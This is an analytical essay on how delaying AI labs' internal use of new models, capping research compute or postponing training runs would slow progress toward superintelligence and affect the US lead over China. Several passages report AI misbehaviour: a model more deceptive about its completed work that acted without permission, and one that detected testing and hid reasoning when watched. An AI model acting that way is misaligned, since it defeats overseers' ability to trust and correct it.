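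We can also use the 9% figure in the loss formula to get a rough estimate. The best public score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 2.3 points in 60 days. At 9% per point, a model 60 days newer would make research about 22% more productive, so a 60-day wait would lose about 11 days of progress. At 15% per point, it would lose 16 or 17 days. Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If the two indices are comparable, a 60-day wait at Anthropic would lose about 20 days per model even at 9% per point.

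## What do simulations predict for waits of 14, 60 and 90 days?

Simulations from early December 2026 suggest that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. Earlier milestones would be delayed less. These results all come from one model of AI progress, which the AI Futures Project built and uses for its forecasts.

### Inside the model

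The model simulates a leading AI company as AI takes over its research. The company has staff and a stock of chips, which it uses to run experiments, run AI agents and train models. Ron Bodkin, who has built a variant of the model, writes in *AI Takeoff* (2026) that the company's computing power grows by about 180% a year on a fixed path. The company therefore still gets its new chips on schedule if its research slows down.

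AI speeds up research by writing code, which lets the company set up more experiments with the same staff, and by helping choose which experiments to run. As AI's judgment about experiments improves, the company learns more from each one. AI researchers call this judgment research taste. In the model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations of the spread among human researchers for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is roughly the gap between an average researcher and the best of seven hundred. If progress is four times as fast as in 2025, AI's taste improves by that much in three months.

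As the company learns more, its software efficiency rises, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. The simulation calculates the company's effective compute by multiplying its software efficiency by all the training compute it has used so far. Effective compute determines how capable the company's AI is. More capable AI then writes more of the code and picks better experiments.

During takeoff, the period when AI goes from automating AI research to far outperforming people, the supply of chips for experiments limits research much more than coding does. A wait therefore probably slows research mainly by holding back improvements in the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run. With a 60-day wait, the taste of the AI helping with research would be about half a standard deviation behind that of the company's newest AI if progress continued at the 2025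 pace, and two standard deviations behind at four times that pace.

In the simulation model, capability rises smoothly, with no separate generations like Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. A wait works the same way as in the delay equation, and training continues during it.

A real rule would come close to this if it covered every version of a model that a company saves during training. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a similar rule, with a wait that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. The company would send an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact weights of each saved version. During the wait, it could keep training that version but could otherwise use it only for safety testing. Wang decided against blocking training during the wait, partly because a block would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

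### From AI researcher to superintelligence

Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay to superintelligence, which comes after both.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
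|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | no estimate |

Lifland gives a single rounded estimate that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A 90-day wait would presumably delay it somewhat more than a 60-day one.

His estimates for the longer waits assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. He calls these assumptions generous. The start date certainly is, since Congress would have had about a month to turn Amodei's proposal into law. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the company follows its rule throughout takeoff, although Anthropic has described the rule as an experiment.

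The AI Futures Project is unsure about many of the model's inputs, such as how fast software is improving now, so it runs the model many times with different values. The figures are medians of these runs, and the results vary widely. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, so the difference between an estimate of 3.5 months and one of 4 matters little.

The delays are large compared with the model's predicted length of takeoff. According to Bodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. Adding Lifland's median delays would move that date to August with a 14-day wait, around the end of October with a 60-day wait, and December with a 90-day wait. These dates are approximate because the median of the delayed dates may not equal the median date plus the median delay. If the rule started in January, progress that would otherwise take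 roughly six months would take nine or ten with a 60-day wait.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. This disagreement has a limited effect on the length of the delay, because the delay from a short wait depends mostly on the total speed-up from better models, not on how long that speed-up takes.

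### More than a day per day

Gould and Bostock's results work out to about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies repeatedly. If researchers have to use older AI in March, the AI they finish in April is worse than it would have been, and they have to wait before using that too.

This also explains why the delay is longer for later milestones. With a 14-day wait, the ratio is about 1 at full automation of AI research, 2 at nearly all white-collar work and 2.6 at superintelligence. By the logarithm rule from the previous section, these ratios mean that better models make research about 3, 7 and 14 times as fast as when the wait began. The simulated speed-ups are probably larger, because growing computing power lowers the ratio for any given speed-up.

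The ratio of delay to waiting time falls as the wait gets longer. Going from a 14-day to a 60-day wait adds 46 days of waiting and 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days of delay per extra day of waiting. One reason for the fall is that a longer wait slows progress, which partly offsets the wait's own effect. In the delay equation, this alone lowers the ratio by about 6% between the two waits if capability doubles every six months, and by about 18% if it doubles every month. The simulated ratio falls by about 20%, so this effect could explain most of the fall if much of the delay builds up late in takeoff, when growth is fastest.

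Growing computing power probably explains some of the rest, since a longer delay gives the company more time to add chips.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his September essay, and their figures support this. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a third of a year. If each further day of waiting added 1.9 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The wait would probably need to be longer than that, because the ratio of delay to waiting should keep falling. By the same calculation, the nine-month wait that AI Futures Project suggested in August would delay superintelligence by at most a year and a half.

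### One model behind every estimate

Lifland's results are consistent with Gould and Bostock's. A 60-day wait is estimated to delay white-collar automation by about 3.5 months and superintelligence, which comes later, by a little over four months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is some evidence that the model was run correctly, but not that the model is right. If it overestimates the research speedup from better AI, both sets of estimates are too high.

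Research taste is an obvious place for such an error, because few people have tried to measure how well AI chooses experiments, and nobody knows whether its judgment will keep improving at the rate built into the model. Bodkin's variant, which he built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, splits taste into two skills. The first is finding small experiments whose gains carry over to a large training run. A company can check this by doing the large run, so it can train AI to get better at it. The second is knowing whether a higher score means that the AI has really improved. This is much harder to check, especially when the AI is good at gaming its tests.

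Bodkin assumes that AI's skill at finding gains that carry over improves by the usual three standard deviations a year, but that its skill at judging real value improves by only half a standard deviation a year. His model then predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, the date is June 2027. The 20-month difference is nearly five times the delay to superintelligence that a 60-day wait causes in Gould and Bostock's simulation.

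If Bodkin is right, a wait would probably slow research less on any given day, because AI from two months ago would be almost as good as today's at judging real value. But takeoff would also last longer, and the rule would apply for more of it. We would have to run his model with a wait to find the total delay.

### Six weeks without a pretraining run

In Lifland's simulations, Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, compared with two to four weeks for a 14-day wait kept in place throughout takeoff. Lifland thinks the simulated effect of the postponement is slightly too small.

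Amodei expects the postponement to matter more. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises the notes to his essay, in which he accepts that Anthropic's continuing small-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. If the company lost two or three days out of 42, it would have made up about 94% of the delay.

They may differ partly because they are talking about different delays. The next flagship model could easily arrive five or six weeks late, and a company's chief executive would probably notice that delay. Lifland measures the delay to capabilities that come several models later. By then, the delay has shrunk because researchers have had time to use the ideas they found during those weeks. A 14-day wait keeps slowing research because it applies to every improvement. A single 14-day wait for a model that made research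 1.25 times as fast would set research back only about three days, roughly the same as Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay.

The model's structure also makes the figure small. Suppose a company whose computing power grows by 180% a year stopped all training for six weeks. Six months after the pause began, its accumulated training compute would be about 7% lower than without the pause. If effective compute was doubling every month by then, the company would make up the 7% in about three days. A company that only postponed one run would lose less, since it could use the chips for other training.

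This calculation multiplies training compute and software together, so an algorithm that researchers find in February makes last summer's training more valuable. But a company usually has to do more training to benefit from a new algorithm. The calculation therefore underestimates how much a gap in training slows progress, which may be part of the reason Lifland thinks his figure is too low.

The simulation assumes smooth progress, so it could underestimate how much time researchers lose. If the postponed run would produce a model that makes research 1.25 times as fast, and that model arrives the full six weeks late, the formula for a single wait gives a loss of about eight days. If the model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the loss is 14 days. These figures are probably too high, because the run can use six weeks of new ideas, which should make the model better. Still, a loss of about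 a week seems at least as plausible as two or three days. Researchers would lose more time if Anthropic extended the postponement, which Amodei says it will do if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

### Cutting computing power instead

A regulator could also slow research by limiting the chips a company may use for it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies record every job they run on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. A cap would then limit the share of computing used for capability research, and companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

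Larsen and Dean, who both work on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is two or three times the delay Lifland estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the cap is also a much more severe rule. In their example of a company without a cap, capability research gets 64% of computing power, so the cap would cut its share by more than three-quarters. They think even a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

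Another calculation gives a similar, slightly smaller delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan reuses the 18-month scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which companies at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research. If they cut that share to 25%, they take 22.1 months.

The delay is only 4.1 months, partly because a company with half as many research chips still progresses about 71% as fast at any given level of capability. As with Gan's pauses, a slower company also has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, where most of the progress happens.

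Gan's formula for the arrival time makes it easy to try other cuts. With T as the number of months takeoff lasts and x as the share of computing power that goes to capability research, it is:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

A share of 50% gives the 18 months at full speed. If full speed instead meant a share of 64%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and still took 18 months, cutting the share to 15% would add about nine months, which is reasonably close to their one-year estimate. This is only weak confirmation, because Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

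The formula also gives a rough estimate of the cap that would match each wait. To match the four weeks that a 14-day wait adds to white-collar automation, companies would have to lower their research share from 50% to about 42%. They would have to lower it to about 28% to match a 60-day wait and about 22% to match a 90-day wait. These estimates mix results from two models, and Gan's takeoff is longer than the one in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. The figures suggest that a long wait slows companies about as much as taking away half of their research chips, even though it leaves every chip running.

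The effect of a larger reduction depends heavily on what happens to computing power afterwards. In Gan's scenario, lowering the research share tenfold, from 50% to 5%, lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 33. But in a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in computing power for research and training slows progress about sixfold in the median case (80% range 3.5 to 8), so six months of progress would take about three years.

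The second calculation compares the company after the cut with one that has ten times as much computing power, and assumes that neither gets new chips. In Gan's scenario, the company keeps adding chips. If its computing power doubled every six months, a company that gave up nine-tenths of its research compute would return to the original amount in 20 months, even if it never raised the share of chips used for research. A limit on the percentage of chips used for research is therefore much weaker over several years than a limit on the number.

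The modified model gives a sixfold slowdown instead of a tenfold one because researchers with a tenth of the chips still find more than a tenth of the improvements, presumably by dropping their least promising experiments first. The chip shortage also slows progress indirectly, because the company needs better algorithms to reach the same capability with less training compute, and the later improvements are the hardest to find. This version also corrects the treatment of training compute described above, so new algorithms no longer improve training that happened before anyone discovered them.

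Caps on computing power have an advantage over a wait even if the AI Futures Project is wrong about research taste. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a cap would slow progress but a wait would not.

In Gan's model, companies would have to nearly halt capability research to lengthen takeoff by years instead of months. Gan considers three competing companies and a rule that sets the same research share for all of them, at the level that would be best for the three together. Takeoff then lasts 69 months. By the formula, the research share would have to be about 0.06%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is another input from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The fall depends on the assumption that safety research keeps making AI less dangerous throughout the extra years.

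A delay of a few weeks has a much smaller effect in the same scenario. Near full speed, one extra month lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) compare caps and waits directly in a rough post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Lifland was responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who prefers to block internal deployment. Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, but say they may change their minds. They consider the two close enough that if one is much easier to get adopted, advocates should push for that one. They also discuss a freeze, which bars any AI above a set level of capability from AI research, however long ago the company trained it.

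If politics were no obstacle, they would combine a cap with a wait or a freeze. A cap slows research immediately because the company loses chips for experiments. A wait has no effect on its first day, since researchers still have the AI they already had. Its effect grows as newer AI that they can't use becomes available, and is largest late in takeoff, when AI improves the most in 60 days.

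## What could make a real delay cost less or more than the simulations say?

A law like the one Amodei proposes would probably delay AI progress by less than the simulations suggest. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, every improvement has to wait 60 days, however small, and superintelligence arrives about four months late. The proposed law would let small improvements through, and companies would rearrange their work around the wait, which the simulated company can't do. The delay could be longer than simulated mainly if a regulator extended the wait for the models that would speed up research most.

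### Which models have to wait

Developers may keep training a model that staff already use, or return to an earlier version and train it differently. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it found in testing. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company hopes to train the same base model (the network as it stood after pretraining) with more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it.

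A wait that begins when training ends could therefore begin on several different dates. If any further training restarts the wait, a company that finds a fault on day 55 has a strong reason not to fix it. If it doesn't, the company can save an early version, keep training it, and have a much stronger model ready for its researchers on day 60.

The legal wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the law also has to say greater than what. Suppose a company finishes a better version every 30 days, each version makes capability research 8% faster than the one before, and three such steps add up to a significant improvement. The cost of a 60-day wait then depends heavily on how the agency makes the comparison:

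| What triggers the wait | Progress lost in every 90 days |
|---|---|
| Every new version | 13 days |
| A version at least three steps ahead of the last model to complete a wait | 6.5 days |
| Every third version, with the versions in between free at once | 2 days |
| A version at least three steps ahead of the one just before it | None |

Under the second rule, if the third version has to wait, so does the fourth, because it is even further ahead of the last model to complete a wait. Under the third rule, the fourth version counts as a small step up from the third, so researchers may use it on day 30, while the weaker third version is still off limits. A rule that judged each improvement separately would produce that result, though an agency would presumably avoid it. Under the last rule, a company that improves its models in small steps never has to wait.

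Lifland's estimates assume that every improvement triggers the wait. The second rule halves the loss in this example, but it helps less as progress speeds up. If new versions came every ten days, researchers would be four versions behind the newest instead of six, and would lose 27% of their progress instead of 37%. A threshold like this might therefore remove a quarter to a half of the simulated delay, which would reduce Lifland's estimate for a 60-day wait from 3.5 months to roughly two.

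The agency would also need a way to measure capability. Epoch AI's index is an obvious choice, but its range for a single model can span nine points, about as much as Anthropic's models have recently gained in four months. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The choice of index could also decide a close case. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but trails it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index.

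A model that scores higher isn't always a better research assistant. In *AI #197*, Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. The engineer behind Tech Trenches went back from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 within weeks and says that the newest model was best avoided for most of the year. These are two customers' impressions, but if a laboratory's own researchers felt the same about a new model, making them wait for it would hardly slow their work.

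The opposite mistake matters more. A model with a barely higher general score might be much better at choosing experiments, and researchers could use it without waiting. An agency would do better to test how much a model speeds up research, but nobody can yet measure that speedup quickly or precisely.

### What safety work passes on

In the simulation, capability researchers get no benefit from a new model until the delay ends. In practice they would get some benefit sooner, because safety and security teams could already be using it. Anthropic's rule permits this early use, and the proposed law would allow narrow exceptions for safety work, according to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, a Spanish-language news report.

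Tools and findings from exempt safety and security work would pass to capability research. A new model that repairs security holes in shared code may also make that code more reliable for developers training the next model. If a safety team finds a way to stop models from claiming to have finished work they abandoned, capability researchers will want to use it too. Suppose a new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, and a quarter of that gain reaches capability researchers through exempt work. A 60-day wait would then set progress back nine days instead of 12.

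The waiting model's outputs could matter more than its tools. On a plain reading, Anthropic's rule stops researchers from having a waiting model write training examples for its successor. But a safety team that gives the model 50,000 programming tasks to see whether it cheats will also end up with thousands of correct solutions. If capability researchers can train the previous model on those solutions, a technique called distillation, the previous model gains some of the new one's ability and might still be too weak to trigger a wait of its own.

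Grading for honesty is harder to separate from grading for correctness. In reinforcement learning, a model that checks whether an answer is honest often has to check whether it is correct, so a better grader would help train a model that is both more honest and more capable.

A regulator could close part of this gap by barring the use of a delayed model's outputs until the model's delay ends, except for safety findings that the company publishes. This would work fairly well for large datasets, which a company has to store somewhere, but badly for advice. In the AI Futures Project's model, better AI speeds up research largely by choosing better experiments, and a ranked list of ten experiments fits on one page.

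### Working without the new model

The formula for lost time assumes that researchers do the same mix of work during a wait as they would have done without it. They could instead bring forward work that the new model would not speed up. Suppose a laboratory with the new model would spend half its time on such work, and the other half on work that takes 50% longer with the old model. Over a 60-day wait, it loses 12 days if it keeps both kinds of work progressing at the same rate, but none if it does only the first kind during the wait and catches up on the second kind afterwards.

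Research tasks can rarely be separated this neatly, because someone has to write the code for an experiment before anyone can interpret the result. If the laboratory could postpone only a third of the affected work, it would still lose eight days. Postponing work also helps only when researchers will soon have the newest model. OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. If models kept arriving at that pace and every one was subject to a 60-day wait, a better model would always be on its way, and the laboratory would eventually have to do the work without it.

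Shifting computing power from the wait to the period after it would help little. A company can't store chip time, but it could lend chips to customers or safety teams during the wait and get extra chips in return afterwards. If chips affect the pace of research as they do in Gan's model, even the best shift of chips from a 60-day wait to the 60 days after it would recover less than one of the 12 lost days. Each additional chip helps less than the last, so the company would gain only slightly more progress after the wait than it gave up during it.

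Improving the software around the older model is more promising. Engineers can give it better tools or let it make more attempts. Raising the step limit was enough for Opus 5.5 to match Fable 5.2's score in VentureBeat's small test. Most of this work would still be useful after the delay, because the new model could use the same tools.

### Testing that would have happened anyway

In the simulations, the company with no waiting period uses each improvement immediately. Real companies usually test a new model first. If testing would have kept the model from researchers for ten days anyway, a 14-day wait adds only four days. At the simulated ratio of 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, superintelligence would arrive about ten days late instead of 37. A 60-day wait would still add 50 days, so the overlap with testing would reduce its effect by only about a sixth.

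The ten days are just an example, but some overlap seems likely at Anthropic, because the company has to clear a new model for internal use before even its safety researchers can work with it. The simulated delay is therefore more likely to be far too high for the 14-day rule than for a 60-day wait.

Testing could also save research time later. Zvi reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model with those faults might misreport an experiment, and the research team might build on the result for weeks before noticing.

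If one new model in ten had a fault that would ruin 30 days of research, catching every such fault in time would save an average of three days per model. A 14-day wait loses about that much research time when the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast. A 60-day wait loses 12 days, so testers would have to find many more faults in the other 46 days to make up for the extra research time lost.

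These savings may grow. Inc. Russia reports on a letter, published on 30 November, from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister. The institute expects that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that slip through could affect later generations of models.

But finding a fault counts as a benefit of waiting only if ordinary testing would have missed it, and OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra without a waiting period. More time may also not help if the tests are unreliable. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Repeating the same tests for another month would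 probably not have changed their answer.

### How much ground a laboratory regains

Some critics of pauses argue that companies quickly make up the lost time. The usual explanation is an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused during a restriction. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives the example of a six-month pause on large training runs. Chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so when the pause ends, companies can train much stronger models than before. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the pause, though they don't fully return to their old path.

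This argument applies well to Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". But according to felipecalerof's post, a final training run uses only about 10% of a company's research and development computing power, so most experiments can continue without it. Lifland's simulation also shows only a small lasting delay.

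A waiting period leaves a much smaller overhang because it slows the research itself. When the wait ends, researchers have a better model but not the discoveries they would have made with it. Their work speeds up to the pace the new model allows, and there is little to push it beyond that. They might have some experiments ready to launch. If these made research 10% faster for the first 30 days, the laboratory would regain three of its 12 lost days. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since experiments already compete for chips.

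Growing computing power also helps recovery, but the AI Futures Project's model already includes it, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Fast recovery after a pause in training is therefore a poor reason to expect fast recovery after a delay in using new models.

The simulated delays also depend on the rule staying in force. If Anthropic dropped its experimental 14-day rule once AI research was fully automated, the delay would probably stay at about two weeks or shrink, instead of growing to 37 days by the time superintelligence arrives.

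### Extensions, experience and autonomous research

The simulations keep the length of each wait fixed, but the proposed law would let an agency extend it. The agency would probably do this for the models that worried it most, and those are likely to be unusually good at research. Suppose four new models each make research 1.25 times as fast as the model before, and a fifth makes it 1.5 times as fast. With 60-day waits, the company loses 68 days in total. If the agency extends the fifth wait to 180 days, and the company has no other new model to use in the meantime, the total rises to 108 days. The 40 days added by this one extension are more than many of the workarounds would save.

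Researchers would also get to know each model later. This adds little by itself, because learning to use a model takes as long after a wait as it would have before. The wait would do more harm to the next model, because developers decide what to train partly from what goes wrong when they use the current model, and they would have to make some of those decisions before using it for research. Safety testers and customers could report some of the current model's weaknesses, but they use it for different work.

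A delay could slow progress more if AI agents do more of the research autonomously. According to Inc. Russia's account of the institute's letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who works closely with one agent can often correct an older model's mistakes, but someone running six agents may have to stop some of them to do so.

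The simulations already include rising automation, so this would lengthen the delay only if automation moved faster than they predict. Automation has recently moved faster than the forecasters expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of their earlier scenario, AI 2027. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Gould and Bostock used the group's most recent takeoff model, which probably accounts for much of this surprise.

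Human oversight, by contrast, would reduce the delay that a waiting period adds. Bodkin's variant divides researchers' time between writing code, judging experiments and overseeing agents, and he considers adding a requirement that people understand and answer for the work. If people had to understand each result before the next step, their reading speed would limit research more and the quality of the newest model would matter less.

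### Checking that a company has waited

The simulated company always obeys the rule, but Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the real one does. It says Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day delay, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. The post also argues against the voluntary rule by quoting a line Amodei wrote in support of a law: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

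Amodei proposes to address the general problem of trust with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express quotes his September claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment that month in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work has begun. Zvi welcomes this but says that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

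A waiting period should be easier to check than most safety commitments. An evaluator would need to know when each version finished training and which teams had used it since, and a company could share both without revealing how the model works. With those records, the evaluator could catch a company that ignored the rule, but not one that labelled capability research as safety work. To catch that, the evaluator would have to read a sample of the jobs, which companies want to keep secret.

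The AI Security Institute says that outsiders often cannot check whether developers meet their own safety requirements, according to Inc. Russia. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, including some on the transparency of automated research. Statements to investors may also help outsiders check developers' claims. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed its pretraining run because the company disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

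Cheating would also become more tempting over time. felipecalerof argues that companies have a stronger incentive to break any restriction when doing so could bring a larger jump in capability. Under a waiting period, that jump is largest late in takeoff. Much of the simulated delay also builds up then, so it depends on companies obeying the rule when they have the most to gain by breaking it.

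## How do delays affect rivals and researchers outside the laboratory?

If only one company observes a waiting period, it can't delay the frontier by more than its own lead. In Lifland's simulations, a 14-day wait delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If only Anthropic waited, and it had been two months ahead of OpenAI, this AI would arrive about four weeks late. If Anthropic's lead had been only ten days, OpenAI would build the AI first, ten days later than Anthropic would have built it without waiting.

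If Anthropic sold a new model during the 14-day delay, OpenAI's researchers might buy access and use it before Anthropic's own capability researchers could. Anthropic's current hold on general releases makes this unlikely, but a company that sold a model while its own capability researchers waited would have to stop rivals from using it for capability research.

A law covering every American laboratory would mostly preserve their ranking. A company just behind the frontier might gain a little if its new models didn't count as significantly more capable and were therefore exempt from the wait. Foreign laboratories would not have to wait, so the effect on them depends on how much of their progress comes from following American ones. A delay in releasing a model mainly affects people who would have used or copied it.

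### Thirteen months on chips alone

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind the American frontier, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The first estimate comes largely from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The longer estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts the computing power of the top American laboratories at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Past growth in capabilities with computing power suggests that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead.

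The think tank then estimates that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, recovers about half of the 13 months. Because that gain is worth two doublings, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Distillation saves so much computing power because a follower can train on good solutions that the leaders' models had to find by trial and error, through reinforcement learning and related techniques. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms use more than half of their computing power on these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one test, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

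In ChinaTalk's view, following the leading laboratory is worth slightly more than distillation alone. It calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. A laboratory a few months behind can buy the same datasets and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price, and can use efficiency gains that others have already paid to prove.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the evidence on distillation patchy and guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several without closing it, which is consistent with a fourfold gain. Epoch AI also notes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance.

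Chinese laboratories also differ considerably in how much they copy. Interconnected argues against the idea that the whole country distils, because Anthropic's February report accused only three of its many laboratories. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture, and the founder of ByteDance has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons is that copying Claude might keep narrowing the gap but would rarely let ByteDance overtake it.

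### What a delay does to the American lead

Suppose American laboratories lead Chinese ones by seven months. Lifland estimates that a 60-day research wait in every American laboratory would delay white-collar automation by about 3.5 months. How much of the lead remains depends on how much the Chinese laboratories also slow down. The table compares the research wait with a rule that doesn't restrict research but delays the release of every new American model by an extra six months.

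| Share of the delay that Chinese laboratories also suffer | Lead after a 60-day research wait | Lead of unreleased US models after a six-month release delay | Lead of released US models after the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half | about 5 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| All | 7 months | 13 months | 7 months |

The bottom row is ChinaTalk's own example of a release delay. If following is worth about six months to Chinese laboratories, and American companies hold their models for six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Customers would still see the usual seven-month difference between American and Chinese products, but the models inside the American companies would be 13 months ahead. A release delay can't widen the gap much beyond that, because the estimated gap with no following at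 all is 13 to 14 months.

A research wait slows the Americans directly, but slows the Chinese only by leaving them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that similar restrictions would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. The table supports this for a 60-day wait, since half the lead remains even if the Chinese don't slow down at all. A 90-day wait would cause a five-month delay and leave a two-month lead. The nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested could use up the whole lead unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too.

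Amodei warned in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, quotes this warning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

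A month of lead may be worth more late in takeoff, when progress is fastest, though the lead might have grown by then. Epoch AI points out that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best AI to speed up their research, which could widen their lead over rivals even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### If the copying stops anyway

Anthropic and OpenAI are already trying to end distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking accounts that appear to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. If that lasted, a release delay would hold Chinese laboratories back much less, because they would already have lost most of the data a delay would deny them.

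A research wait in America would also affect Chinese developers less, but the Americans would start further ahead. If the American lead grew to 13 months and Chinese progress no longer depended on American models, a 60-day wait would still leave a lead of 9.5 months.

ChinaTalk doubts that the new defences will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide its actions. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a developer's computer, the developer can record every step and use the test results to choose which attempts to train on. Chinese laboratories have probably copied coding more than any other skill, and coding also matters most for automating AI research. Delaying a model's release would therefore deprive them of the training examples they most want.

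New American chip rules could matter more than either kind of delay. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. At roughly three months per doubling, losing all of it would set China back by only about 1.3 months.

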